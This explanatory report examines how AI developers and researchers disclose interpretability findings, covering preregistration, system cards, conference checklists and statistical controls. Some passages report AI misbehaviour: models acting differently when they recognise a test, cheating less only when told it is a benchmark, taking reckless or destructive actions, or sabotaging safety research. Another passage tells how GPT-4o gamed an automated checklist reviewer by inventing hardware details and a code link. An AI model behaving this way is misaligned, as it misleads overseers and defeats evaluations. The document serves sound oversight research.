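Some interpretability researchers already write down predictions. A team led by the alignment researcher TurnTrout did so informally while studying a network that finds cheese in a maze, to guard against hindsight bias. Bugaud's *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks* proposes a formal version, in which researchers must register a falsifiable prediction before generating the test data and then run interventions with controls. For AI evaluations more generally, *Evaluation Cards* (2026) asks whether the developers publicly registered their design beforehand, including whether they would have access to the model's weights or internal activations.

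A plan has to specify the method of measurement as well as the pass mark. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) set four numerical pass marks before analysing a tiny network. One required a correlation above 0.99 between the predicted and measured effects of changing single components. The planned prediction method gave correlations between −0.63 and 0.59 across five training runs. McCann replaced it with a method that matches the measured effect by mathematical identity, so the network was bound to meet that pass mark.

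The paper acknowledges this and reports that the network failed the only substantive criterion, with an error 1.74 times the limit. It calls a change in the training procedure its "one deviation" from the original plan, even though it also describes replacing the prediction method and the planned reference model. Because McCann describes all these changes, readers can discount the automatic passes.

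### A registration for 100 scam emails

Suppose the laboratory with the email assistant has used a set of practice emails to find a "scam" feature. It now wants to trace how features influence one another, from email to reply, on 100 new emails, and then intervene. Before starting, the team could file the following plan, in which all the thresholds are invented for illustration.

| Entry | What the laboratory writes down | What it can keep private |
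|---|---|---|
| Model and tools | Code names for one model version and one feature dictionary | Architecture, layer, dictionary size, training data |
| History | Number of practice emails, features and criteria tried so far | The features themselves |
| Prompts | A list of 1,000 scam emails and a rule for drawing from it until 100 qualify | Nothing, if the emails contain no personal data |
| Exclusions | An email qualifies if the assistant warns the user in at least 8 of 10 replies; the paper will report how many emails failed | Nothing |
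| Feature labels | "Scam": deception to obtain money or passwords. "Urgency": pressure to act quickly | Feature numbers and directions |
| Predicted trace | "Scam" is among the ten strongest influences on the warning in at least 70 emails | The full traces |
| Predicted interventions | Setting "scam" to zero removes the warning in at least 60 emails; doing the same to "urgency", or to a random feature of similar strength, removes it in at most 10 | The code |
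| Success criterion | At most 2 of 10 replies still contain a warning, as judged by someone who doesn't know which feature the team changed | Nothing |

Suppose that removing the "scam" feature works in 35 emails and removing a random feature works in 6. The 95% interval for the "scam" result is roughly 26% to 45%, so the prediction of 60 has failed, and the team must report that. They can still report that the feature has an effect, since 35 is far more than 6, but other parts of the model evidently contribute to the warning. Without the plan, the team could have counted replies with a milder warning as successes, or published a few of the 35 successes without mentioning the prediction of 60.

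Tracing may turn up unexpected features. The team can add a second dated entry with the features' labels and predicted effects before intervening on them, much as Anthropic finalized its labels before intervening on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

A company can register its plan without publishing it immediately. According to *Preregistering NLP Research* (2021), OSF lets researchers keep a registration private for up to four years, and AsPredicted lets them do so indefinitely. A company that doesn't want to give its plan to an outside site could instead publish a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the file. Nobody can recover the plan from the string, but once the company releases the file, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the text hasn't changed.

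If the company hashes each entry separately, it can later reveal the predictions and keep the feature numbers secret. It should add a long random string to each entry before hashing it. Otherwise an outsider could hash every number from 1 to 100,000 and see which one matches.

A company that registers its analysis plans privately could file ten conflicting ones and reveal only the one that matches the results. A numbered public log with a hash of every plan would at least show that the other nine exist.

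A laboratory can't easily prove that it wrote its plan before seeing the results. A timestamp shows that the document existed by a given date, but the laboratory has had the model all along and could have traced the emails a week earlier. It can make cheating less useful by picking the emails at random, for example with the winning numbers of a lottery named in advance and drawn after the filing date. The team then can't select the 100 emails that best support its claim, though it could still have tuned its success criterion on the full list.

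Registering a plan for the next model would help with that, but a company can study its own models long before release, so the team would have to register the plan before training ends. The plan also couldn't identify features by number, because a new model needs a new dictionary. The team would instead have to register a procedure for finding the "scam" feature, which would be a more demanding test of whether its method works.

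## Model cards and system cards

AI companies already publish a disclosure document, called a model card, system card or safety report, with most major models. Some now use it to report interpretability findings. The format comes from a much shorter document that a team mostly at Google designed to show where a model fails and for whom.

### The original proposal

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell et al., 2019) proposed that every released model should come with a short document in nine sections. The first identifies the model and its version, and the second states what its developers do and don't intend it for. The third, on factors, lists the groups and conditions that might affect performance, such as a person's skin type or the kind of camera. The other six cover metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative results, ethical considerations, and caveats.

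*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell et al., 2019) recommends that developers report results for each factor separately and then for combinations of factors, because a single accuracy figure can hide large differences between groups. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial systems that guess a person's gender from a photograph, and found error rates of up to 34.7% for darker-skinned women but no more than 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

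### Breaking down a result by prompt type

Researchers can do the same for findings about a model's internals, with kinds of prompt in place of groups of people. In the scam-email example, setting the "scam" feature to zero removed the assistant's warning in 35 of 100 emails, and removing a random feature did so in 6. Suppose the laboratory now sorts the emails by type, with these invented results:

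| Type of email | Emails | Warning removed with "scam" at zero | Warning removed with a random feature at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake invoices, in English | 40 | 28 (70%) | 2 |
| Lottery wins, in English | 30 | 6 (20%) | 2 |
| Romance scams, in English | 20 | 1 (5%) | 1 |
| All kinds, in Portuguese | 10 | 0 | 1 |

The overall rate of 35% doesn't describe any of these rows. The feature matters a lot for fake invoices and perhaps not at all for romance scams, so "fraudulent invoice" would be a better label than "scam". A company that used the feature to monitor its assistant would also learn from these rows which scams the monitor is likely to miss.

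The last row shows a drawback of breaking results down by category. Zero out of ten is compatible with a true rate of up to about 28%, and because the row mixes several kinds of scam, readers can't tell whether the language or the content made the difference. Separating the two would take many more Portuguese emails. The laboratory should also register the categories in advance, with the rest of its plan.

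*Latent Introspection* (Kulveit, 2026) tested whether Qwen 32B, an open model, can detect that researchers have inserted a concept into its earlier activations. With an ordinary prompt, its sensitivity was 0.3%. When the prompt included accurate information about how introspection in AI works, sensitivity rose to 39.9%, while false positives rose by only 0.6%. Averaging over equal numbers of both prompts would give about 20%, which is wrong for either one. Someone who reported only the ordinary prompt would have concluded that the model lacks the ability.

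### How the cards grew

OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, published in March 2023, was about 60 pages long. The word "system" indicated that it also covered the filters and policies around the model. Much of the card described tests for dangerous behaviour and what OpenAI had done about the results. In the accompanying technical report, OpenAI withheld the model's size, architecture and training data, citing competition and safety. The documents were coming to include more about risk and fewer of the basic facts about the model that Mitchell and colleagues had put first.

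Companies have not always published model cards on time. On 9 April, Fortune (2025) reported that Google had still not released one for Gemini 2.5 Pro, although the company had promised at a summit in Seoul a year earlier to disclose its models' capabilities and limitations. When the card came out, an AI governance expert called it "meager", and Fortune noted that Meta's card for Llama 4 was about as thin. OpenAI issued no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was not a frontier model. Google now puts its full evaluation results in separate safety reports and summarises them in its model cards.

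Some recent documents are very long. In Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, the section on white-box evidence (evidence from the model's internals) starts more than 110 pages in.

Companies also correct their cards after release. Two days after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic listed several corrections, including figures labeled with the wrong model's name. OpenAI updated its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publication to clarify which alignment tests it had built after training the model, and added that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability. To judge whether training could have been tuned to a test, readers need to know when the company built it. It's good that OpenAI clarified this, and its dated change log lets readers see that the first version was less clear.

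### What recent cards report about model internals

The most detailed recent example is for Claude Mythos 5.2, which has the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 but weaker safeguards. Anthropic wanted to know how often the model internally treats a situation as a test and lets that affect its behavior. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge then scored the transcript from 1 to 10. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or higher in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

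The card discloses a fair amount, including a definition, a scale, a threshold and figures for earlier models. But its 43% figure is easy to misread, as *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out. It counts only transcripts that scored 6 or more, meaning that the readouts connect the awareness to a concrete choice. Scores from 2 to 5 cover both weak evidence of awareness and awareness that affected nothing. The model could therefore have recognised the test in far more than 43% of transcripts, and the figure doesn't show how many.

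The score also doesn't measure how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour. A judge may see a thought about testing next to a cautious decision and link them, even if the model would have made the same decision anyway. To measure this effect, researchers would have to suppress the awareness and rerun the task. Anthropic reported such an experiment in its September 2025 card for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Suppressing internal representations of being tested increased misbehaviour in some settings. According to cheema, the Mythos 5.2 card offers almost no estimate of the effect's direction or size.

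The uncertainty in the rise from 36% to 43% depends on the number of transcripts. With 100 independent transcripts per model, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about −6 to 20 percentage points, so the rise could be chance. With 1,000 per model, it would run from about 3 to 11 percentage points.

Outsiders can measure part of the effect through behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) placed Fable 5.2 in a test environment that tempts it to cheat, and it took the shortcut in 34% of runs. Adding one line saying the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut this to 7%. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The work took a few days and covered a single environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. It doesn't show what happens inside the model, but it suggests that the effect missing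 from the card may be large.

Figures like these also lose their conditions when others repeat them. Digital Applied (2026), summarising the earlier Fable 5 card, reports that about 24% of training episodes showed awareness of being graded, almost always unspoken and visible only through interpretability tools. That figure applies to coding environments with a high risk of gaming the grader, not to training as a whole. The card's executive summary also cites interpretability analyses next to its finding that Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Many people will read only the summary, so it needs at least a pointer to the method and the counts.

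OpenAI relies more on the model's written reasoning. Its GPT-6 Astra card has a chapter of about 28 pages on how well monitors can catch misbehaviour, and no heading in the first nine chapters mentions interpretability or activations. OpenAI measures what it calls verbalized metagaming, which is the model's written reasoning about how it will be graded. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, opens with training, internal deployment, dangerous capabilities and safeguards, and has a section on deception about obstacles to a task. All of these are mainly questions about behaviour, so the disclosure rules for interpretability would not apply to them.

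Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance in its chapter on chemical, biological and nuclear risks. The section is less than a page long, which leaves little room to describe a method.

These differences make the companies hard to compare. A model that rarely writes about being graded might still represent it internally, so a low figure from OpenAI and a high one from Anthropic could describe similar models. *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (Allison-Hope and Wallace, 2026) argues that AI companies should adopt standard topics and formats, like those used in financial reporting. It also borrows the idea of material information, facts whose omission could change a reader's decision. By that standard, a company that cites a feature as evidence of safety should report how many features it tried.

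### How complete the cards are

Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) examined 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Developers filled in the training section most often and the sections on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation least often, even though the template includes them all. Most of these models are open, so users can at least run the missing tests themselves.

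The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford University, scores large developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators covering topics such as training data, computing power, risks and use.

| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 (Meta) |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 (the BigCode project) |
| December 2025 | 13 | 40 | 95 (IBM) |

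For the 2024 edition, the researchers asked companies to submit their own reports, and each company disclosed new information on about 17 indicators on average. This fits the evidence from clinical trials that authors report more when asked for specific missing facts. The drop in scores in 2025 is harder to interpret, because the researchers changed the indicators and added companies such as xAI and DeepSeek. The index doesn't test how well a company supports claims about a model's internals, so a company could score 100 without reporting any controls for an interpretability experiment.

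Comparisons of safety testing also show large gaps between developers. In a July 2025 table, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists more than ten biological and chemical evaluations over 16 pages for Anthropic and none for DeepSeek.

A longer system card doesn't necessarily make its results easier to check. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research centre Simula, compared that card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Simula found that outsiders can't reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results because they depend on internal test frameworks, large computing budgets or settings unavailable to customers. It rated Anthropic above OpenAI and Google for disclosing contamination, where a model has seen test answers in training, but found that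 Anthropic had stopped giving some of the details.

Simula's harshest criticism is about presentation. The card reports the UK AI Security Institute's finding that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks, but Anthropic put it beneath a reassuring headline. A checklist would give Anthropic full credit for reporting that number but can't ensure that readers notice it.

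A prominent number in a system card may not explain the company's decision. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* argues that outsiders should be able to follow the steps from a measured behaviour to a safety claim, and then to the remaining risk. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the Mythos 5.2 card, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts Anthropic's decision on biological risk but complains that readers don't know what higher score would have changed it. An internal readout has the same problem if nobody states in advance what result would delay a release.

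### Laws and commitments

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it. For the most capable models, companies must send the EU's AI Office a risk assessment report with at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, which is a good safeguard against hand-picked examples. The code also calls for adequate access for evaluators, which can include access to the model's internals. It therefore covers interpretability claims that a company uses in its risk assessment, but the full report goes to the regulator and the public gets at most a summary. The code doesn't cover research papers about the same model.

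California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Large developers must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators took part. They generally have to describe the kind of information they redact and justify each redaction. The law doesn't mention interpretability. It prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which could cover a false claim about a model's internals. But a company could comply without publishing a success rate or a control for its interpretability claims. New York's similar RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027 and has the same gap.

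According to Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), key AI companies have committed to giving outside evaluators access to their operations. Evaluators can use this access to check interpretability claims only if it includes the model's internals, and readers benefit only if the evaluators can publish what they find.

### Why access is not enough

Outside evaluators already work with the companies, and their reports show how much the evaluations depend on the terms of that work. Before the release of Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had ten business days of access through the API, the interface that customers' programs use, and could see the model's reasoning. Anthropic also supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire and let METR interview a staff member. For Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) again relied on API access and information from Anthropic. METR received no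 payment and drafted the summary itself, but Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR approved it.

METR's API access was useful for studying whether the models can automate AI research. It would not have been enough to check the 43% figure for evaluation awareness, because an API returns text and not activations. A company can truthfully announce that outsiders examined its model even when they could not test the claim that matters.

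To test the 43% figure, an auditor would need the full set of transcripts, the internal readouts and the judge's instructions. The auditor could pair each transcript with the readouts from a different transcript and have the judge score these mismatched pairs. If 30% of them still scored 6 or more, much of the original figure would probably come from the judge's tendency to find connections between unrelated material. A rate of 2% would make the figure much more credible. The auditor could publish this result without revealing the weights, the prompts or any individual readout.

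## Reporting checklists at machine-learning conferences

Reviewers at a machine-learning conference can reject a paper for missing information, whereas nobody can send back a system card for that reason. These conferences review full papers and are the field's main place of publication, as journals are in medicine. NeurIPS, a leading conference, first required authors to fill in a reporting checklist in 2019. The current checklist mentions closed models and also applies to interpretability papers. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026), for example, has it attached.

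### From the 2019 list to the 2026 form

*Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) describes the first full use of the checklist. It had 17 entries: three on models and algorithms, three on theoretical claims and 11 on experimental results. Authors answered yes, no or not applicable at submission and again with the final version. The entries on explaining any excluded data and on reporting the exact number of evaluation runs, both in the results section, would be very useful in interpretability.

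In 2021, the NeurIPS organisers introduced a broader paper checklist, which they said drew on the reproducibility list, model cards and other conferences' ethics guidelines (NeurIPS, 2021). ICML (another large conference) and ACL Rolling Review (which handles papers on language processing) later based their own lists on it.

The 2026 NeurIPS form has 16 questions. The first eight cover the claims, proofs and experiments, and the rest cover matters such as ethics, licences, research on people and the use of language models. Authors answer yes, no or N/A and add a justification of one or two sentences, even for N/A. NeurIPS shows the answers to reviewers, publishes them with accepted papers and rejects any paper that lacks the form.

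An honest "no" is generally not a reason to reject a paper. But a "no" to whether the abstract matches the results, or to whether the paper discloses what others need to reproduce them, "will not be perceived well by the reviewers."

The answer N/A can mean "not applicable" or "not available". Authors can choose it when a theory paper has no training data to describe, or when a company has the data but refuses to describe it. Readers can distinguish these cases only by reading the justification.

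### Error bars, code and closed models

The question on statistics is whether the paper reports "error bars suitably and correctly defined" or other appropriate information about statistical significance. To answer "yes", authors need error bars, confidence intervals or significance tests at least for the experiments that support their main claims. They should also state which "factors of variability" the error bars capture, such as random initialization.

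The form has an item on "open access to the data and code", with enough instructions to reproduce the main results. But "no" is allowed, and "papers cannot be rejected simply for not including code" unless the code is central to the contribution. The guidelines that NeurIPS publishes with the form give "no because the code is proprietary" as an acceptable answer.

For closed-source models, the form allows limited access, for example only for registered users, but other researchers should have "some path to reproducing or verifying the results." This suits a paper about a model's answers, but what it requires of a paper about activations is much less clear. Authors might point to a trial on an open model, as Anthropic could for its natural language autoencoders, but that would test only the method.

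### How authors answered in 2019

The share of accepted NeurIPS papers with code rose from under 50% in 2018 to 74.4% in 2019. The checklist can't explain the whole increase, because NeurIPS also introduced a policy that year that expected, but didn't require, code for new algorithms. ICML reached 67% in 2019 with a policy that only encouraged authors to submit code. Pineau and colleagues report no conclusive evidence that the programme improved the papers.

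Authors from industry rarely supplied code with their first submission, but most reported supplying it by the final deadline. Commercial secrecy is therefore not always an obstacle to disclosure, although releasing the code for a new algorithm harms a company's business much less than releasing the weights of its main product.

Some of the checklist answers look doubtful. Researchers said they had provided code for about 40% of submissions, and at least one reviewer confirmed this for 71.5% of those. Reviewers may have overlooked the code in some of the others. Researchers also marked error bars as not applicable for 36% of submissions, although only 9% of submissions were mainly about theory. Many of them had probably run experiments without measuring the variation in their results.

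Only 34% of reviewers found the checklist answers useful for judging a paper. These reviewers gave higher scores, but they may have been reading better papers.

### A language model as the checker

In trials of clinical checklists, reporting improved more when a knowledgeable person compared the text with the list. Doing this by hand for every NeurIPS submission would take too much work, so Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues (2024) tried a language model in *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers*. Authors who volunteered could upload a paper before the 2024 deadline. For each of the 15 questions then on the checklist, OpenAI's GPT-4 received the paper and the author's answer and justification, and returned comments and a score, which reviewers did not see.

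The assistant processed 234 submissions and flagged at least eight answers in each as needing improvement. In a later survey of only 63 people, all volunteers, 70% said they found it useful and 70% said they would make changes. Of the 52 responses that described problems, 20 said the assistant was inaccurate and 14 said it was too strict. One author said it had mistaken a thought experiment for a real one and asked for details of the setup.

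Authors often changed their checklist responses more than their papers. Of the 35 authors who described planned changes, 14 said they would write better justifications and only six said they would add details about experiments, data or computing. In 39 of the 40 cases where authors submitted a paper twice, they rewrote at least one justification, and more than half of those at least doubled in length.

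Goldberg and colleagues then tested whether authors could game the assistant. They had a second model, GPT-4o, use the assistant's feedback to rewrite the justifications over three rounds, without changing the papers. Scores rose on 14 of the 15 questions. GPT-4o invented a description of hardware in one answer and a web address for the code in another, and the assistant gave both answers full marks.

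GPT-4 is now far behind the best models, so a checker built today should make fewer mistakes, but authors can use the better models too. It would be safer to hide the justifications from the checker and make it find where the paper states each fact. A person could then confirm the passage in seconds.

### The form applied to an interpretability paper

*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) examines when a finding about one model's internals should hold for another. Trott studied attention heads, components that let a language model draw on earlier words, in Pythia, a family of small open models. Some heads attend mostly to the immediately preceding token (a word or part of a word). These heads emerged at a similar point in training in every model, after roughly 2 billion tokens, but their position in the network varied more.

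A reader can fill in much of the 2026 form from the text of the paper:

| Subject of the question | What the paper discloses |
|---|---|
| Scope of the claims | Different training runs of four sizes of Pythia |
| Limitations | Measuring where a head attends does not establish what it does |
| Code and data | A link to a public repository |
| Experimental details | Nine training runs per size, 16 stages of training, ten stories of about 1,000 words |
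| Variability | A separate curve for every training run, next to the average |
| Computing resources | A 2022 Mac laptop |
| Licences | Apache 2.0 for the models, a non-commercial Creative Commons licence for the stories |

These are good disclosures, and they show that almost anyone could repeat the work. But the 16 questions don't cover one of the most important facts in the paper. In a footnote, Trott reports trying other measures of attention, such as one that compares a head's attention to the preceding token with its attention to the current one. The results on timing were essentially the same, but the results on position were not. Readers therefore have more reason to trust the finding about timing, but they know this only because Trott volunteered these results.

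The form has no questions about how many measures, components or prompts the researchers tried, or which predictions they made beforehand. It also has no questions about controls, such as random directions, or about who named a feature and how accurate the name is. It covers failed experiments only under computing resources, where authors should disclose whether the whole project used more computing power than the reported experiments. An author can answer truthfully by giving a number of processor hours, without mentioning what failed.

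Researchers also cannot easily publish failed interventions separately. NeurIPS now accepts papers on negative results, but the result must be surprising and change how people understand an important question. A report that an intervention had no effect on ninety emails would rarely qualify.

In the earlier example, a paper describes only the ten successes from 100 scam emails. Suppose the researchers generate 20 replies to each of the ten, and 190 of the 200 replies lack the warning. They report a rate of 95%, with an interval of 91% to 97%, and correctly state that the interval reflects variation between replies. On the checklist, they answer "yes" on error bars and "no, the code is proprietary" on materials. A reviewer might object that the claims are too broad, but nothing on the form would show that the researchers had tested 90 other emails.

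### What REFORMS adds

In *REFORMS*, Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues (2023) offer a 32-item checklist for what they call ML-based science, which uses a machine-learning model's performance as evidence for a scientific claim. They had fields such as medicine and sociology in mind and exclude research that only develops new methods. Probing a language model still fits their definition rather well, because researchers cite the probe's accuracy as evidence about what the larger model represents.

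The first REFORMS item covers the population or distribution that the claim is about. Kapoor and colleagues point out that Pineau's list had no such item, because methods researchers usually try to improve a score on a standard dataset. For the email assistant, the population might be all scam emails that customers receive, or only English-language ones from a public collection. Further items cover where the sample came from, why it represents the population and which cases the researchers excluded. All of these items apply directly to prompts.

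The items on data leakage also apply to probes. Leakage occurs when information from the test data gets into training and makes a model look better than it is. If the 1,000 labelled emails include many copies of the same 50 scam templates, a random split will put copies of one template in both the training and test sets. The probe can then score well by recognising templates, even if the assistant has no general representation of fraud. The researchers should keep all copies of a template in the same set and report that they did.

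REFORMS also covers baselines, uncertainty and the contexts in which the authors don't expect their findings to hold. Kapoor and colleagues cite a study of 1,792 papers whose authors had said they would share their data on request, and 93% did not. A checklist for closed models should therefore count only materials the company has already released, not those it promises to release.

### Papers that never go to a conference

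NeurIPS requires its checklist for papers submitted to the conference, so a company doesn't have to complete it for work it publishes only on its own website, as Anthropic does with *Circuits Updates*. The company may have an internal checklist, but companies don't appear to publish their answers. A company can therefore publish a paper on a closed model without answering even the questions NeurIPS asks, such as the one on error bars.

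STREAM, a standard for reporting tests of dangerous capabilities in system cards, is the closest thing to a checklist for documents on company websites. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues developed it in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) with advice from 23 experts, some of them at AI companies. It has 28 criteria, and the first version covers only benchmarks on chemical and biological weapons. For each criterion, a report gets one point, half a point or nothing, according to written rules for minimum and full credit. Only information in the report itself counts.

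Many of the criteria would work for findings about a model's internals. Developers should state which version of the model they tested and how it differs from the released version. They should give the number of test items, explain how they chose any subset and report how many times they ran the test. If a language model did the grading, they should say whether anyone compared its grades with those of human experts. They should also say whether they set the threshold for a worrying result before or after running the test, and what evidence would disprove their conclusion.

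One criterion is that developers should print a sample question and state whether it is representative. This is especially useful against hand-picked examples. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of a question at the 54th percentile of difficulty. Interpretability researchers could likewise report that an intervention had a larger effect on the printed email than on 96 of the other 99.

Outsiders can apply STREAM without the company's help. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied it to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two of them usually scored each test separately, all three settled disagreements, and the companies could then object. Of the 23 criteria they counted, at least one report partly met each of 16, and no report met the other seven. None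 included a sample question or a concrete description of what would falsify its conclusions. All three researchers had also helped write STREAM. The reports came out before STREAM did, so these results can't show whether the standard has improved reporting.

The best example from Reed and colleagues shows how much one detail can matter. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a test of solving problems in virology laboratories, so o3 appeared to be no better. The models had to choose one correct answer from a list. When the test's designers later used their recommended format, in which a model must select every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier format may have hidden the improvement. OpenAI had disclosed the format, but readers could not have known how it affected the results.

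STREAM also lets a company leave out a sensitive detail and still get credit if it gives the detail to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and prints that body's statement in the report. A company that won't publish its feature numbers or its full set of prompts could do the same. The institute could confirm, for instance, that the researchers tried 100 emails and that the ten in the paper were the only successes.

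## Disclosure rules proposed for interpretability research

Interpretability researchers have proposed disclosure rules that cover some of the gaps in the NeurIPS form. Some want authors to state the assumptions behind each claim. Others want statistical controls, because standard methods can find convincing structure in networks that have learned nothing.

### Stating the assumptions behind a causal claim

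Economists who claim that a policy raised wages have to explain why their comparison isolates the effect of the policy. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, want the same from interpretability researchers who claim that part of a model causes its behaviour. They propose five requirements:

1. Authors state in the abstract whether they are making a causal claim or reporting an association.
2. If the claim is causal, they name the identification strategy, which is the kind of experiment and reasoning that should establish the cause.
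3. They include a numbered section of assumptions in the main text, with the evidence for each and the reason it is plausible.
4. For each core assumption, they test it, analyse what happens if it fails, or say what finding would count against it.
5. They discuss how their conclusions would change if the key assumptions were false.

Lin and Liu sum up their argument as "validation is not identification." Validation shows that an intervention had the expected effect, while identification shows why that effect points to one mechanism rather than another. Their clearest example is a 2024 paper by Makelov and colleagues on activation patching. Patching the direction that seemed to represent a known feature changed the model's behaviour as expected, but activating another direction, at right angles to the first, produced the same change. The first experiment alone would have looked like a success,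 but it couldn't have shown which direction the model normally relies on.

A well-known 2023 paper by Wang and colleagues described a circuit in GPT-2. A circuit is a small part of a network that researchers consider responsible for one behaviour, in this case working out who receives something in a sentence. The rule would have required the paper to list three assumptions: that the circuit includes every route by which the model does this, that patching doesn't activate a parallel route, and that the chosen score captures the behaviour. Makelov and colleagues later raised the problem of parallel routes.

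The rule applies only to causal language, so authors could avoid it by writing that a "scam" feature "tracks" fraud and letting readers infer causation. The first requirement forbids this ambiguity, but only a reviewer could enforce it. Lin and Liu also acknowledge that authors might paste in standard paragraphs, and they want reviewers to distinguish real assumptions from perfunctory ones.

### What the audits found

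To see how often authors already do this, Lin and Liu had one coder examine ten papers, including the main text. None had a section on identification assumptions. Six discussed their assumptions in part, and four didn't state them. None included a test that could have refuted an assumption, although three had a partial analysis. Two papers, both mainly critiques of existing methods, distinguished validation scores from causal claims. Three did so in part, and five treated a validation score as support for a causal claim without distinguishing the two.

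One of the ten papers was Anthropic's 2024 paper on features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a closed model. The coder found no explicit assumptions in it and no tests of assumptions. Lin and Liu picked the papers deliberately, so the counts don't show how common these gaps are across the field.

In a larger audit, two coders independently classified 30 papers from their abstracts and basic details such as title and venue. They agreed to very different degrees on the four questions:

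| Question | Same answer | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| What kind of claim does the abstract make? | 80% | 0.56 |
| Do the authors disclose their assumptions? | 57% | 0.26 |
| Do they include a test that could refute them? | 77% | 0.52 |
| Do they use a validation score as causal support? | 77% | 0.43 |

Kappa corrects for the agreement that two coders would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

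Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. On the disclosure of assumptions, the coders agreed on 17 of the 30 papers, or 57%. The published kappa of about 0.26 implies that chance alone would have produced about 42% agreement, since (0.57 − 0.42) / (1 − 0.42) ≈ 0.26.

Neither coder found a dedicated assumptions section in any of the 30 papers. This is weak evidence that the papers lack one, because the coders read only abstracts and such a section would be in the main text. Lin and Liu nevertheless treat it as their most robust result. The audit of ten papers is much more informative.

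Lin and Liu found that 19 or 26 of the 30 papers used a validation score as causal support, depending on how they resolved the disagreements. The 19 papers counted under the stricter rule included all six on sparse autoencoders but only two of the seven on activation patching, perhaps because researchers had already published warnings about patching. One author also coded 20 of the abstracts and put 16 in this category. Another coder went through the 30 papers again and agreed with the earlier verdicts on assumptions barely more often than expected by chance (κ = 0.08).

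Lin and Liu argue that the low agreement between coders strengthens their case because it shows that authors don't state assumptions clearly. That may be true, but a vague scoring rule would also produce low agreement. The coders differed over whether an informal remark about limitations counts as partial disclosure, which a better rule could settle.

If two assessors scoring a paper against a twelve-item checklist agree on 57% to 80% of their marks, they will differ on about two to five items. If each difference is half a point in the same direction, their totals will be one to two and a half points apart. Ranking one paper above another because it scored 7 instead of 6 would therefore be a mistake.

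### Pitfalls and a community that revises the rules

Lan and colleagues also want guidelines, but they think the field is too young for permanent ones. They propose an online platform where researchers post replications, failed experiments and criticisms, and use them to debate possible rules. For example, someone might propose making a test compulsory because one study found it useful, and others could then show that the study was flawed.

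Their general advice includes testing explanations on altered inputs and on data that the researchers didn't use to develop them. They also give examples of rules for particular methods:

| Method | What can go wrong | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|
| Probing | The information is present, but the model doesn't use it | Follow the probe with an intervention |
| Activation patching | The result depends on how the researchers corrupt the prompt | Use several kinds of prompt and track how the result varies |
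| Sparse autoencoders | A feature misses some cases of its concept because another feature has absorbed them | Measure how many cases the feature catches, and use interventions to investigate the misses |
| Steering (changing activations to direct the output) | The effect weakens on unfamiliar inputs | Test it on diverse benchmarks |

Absorption could explain one of the invented results in the email example, where removing the "scam" feature affected most fake invoices but few lottery scams. A separate "lottery" feature may activate on those emails instead. Readers won't find out whether this happened if the paper reports only the emails on which "scam" is strongest.

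Lan and colleagues' warning about a false sense of rigour applies to these rules too. A laboratory could follow the rule on patching, for instance, by using three kinds of prompt that all have the same flaw. Lan and colleagues therefore want the rules to be minimal and open to revision, and they want auditors to treat compliance as one consideration among many. The platform has no users yet, and researchers get little credit for checking other people's work. They hope that public profiles listing each person's reviews and replications would help.

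### Running the method on a random network

Researchers can replace a model's weights with random numbers and repeat the analysis to check whether a method finds things that aren't there. Whatever the method finds in the random network can't be something the network learned.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns this control into a statistical test. Researchers create B random versions of the model, apply the same method to each, and compute

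p = (1 + number of random versions that score at least as well as the real model) / (B + 1)

With 20 random versions, the smallest possible p is 1/21 ≈ 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05.

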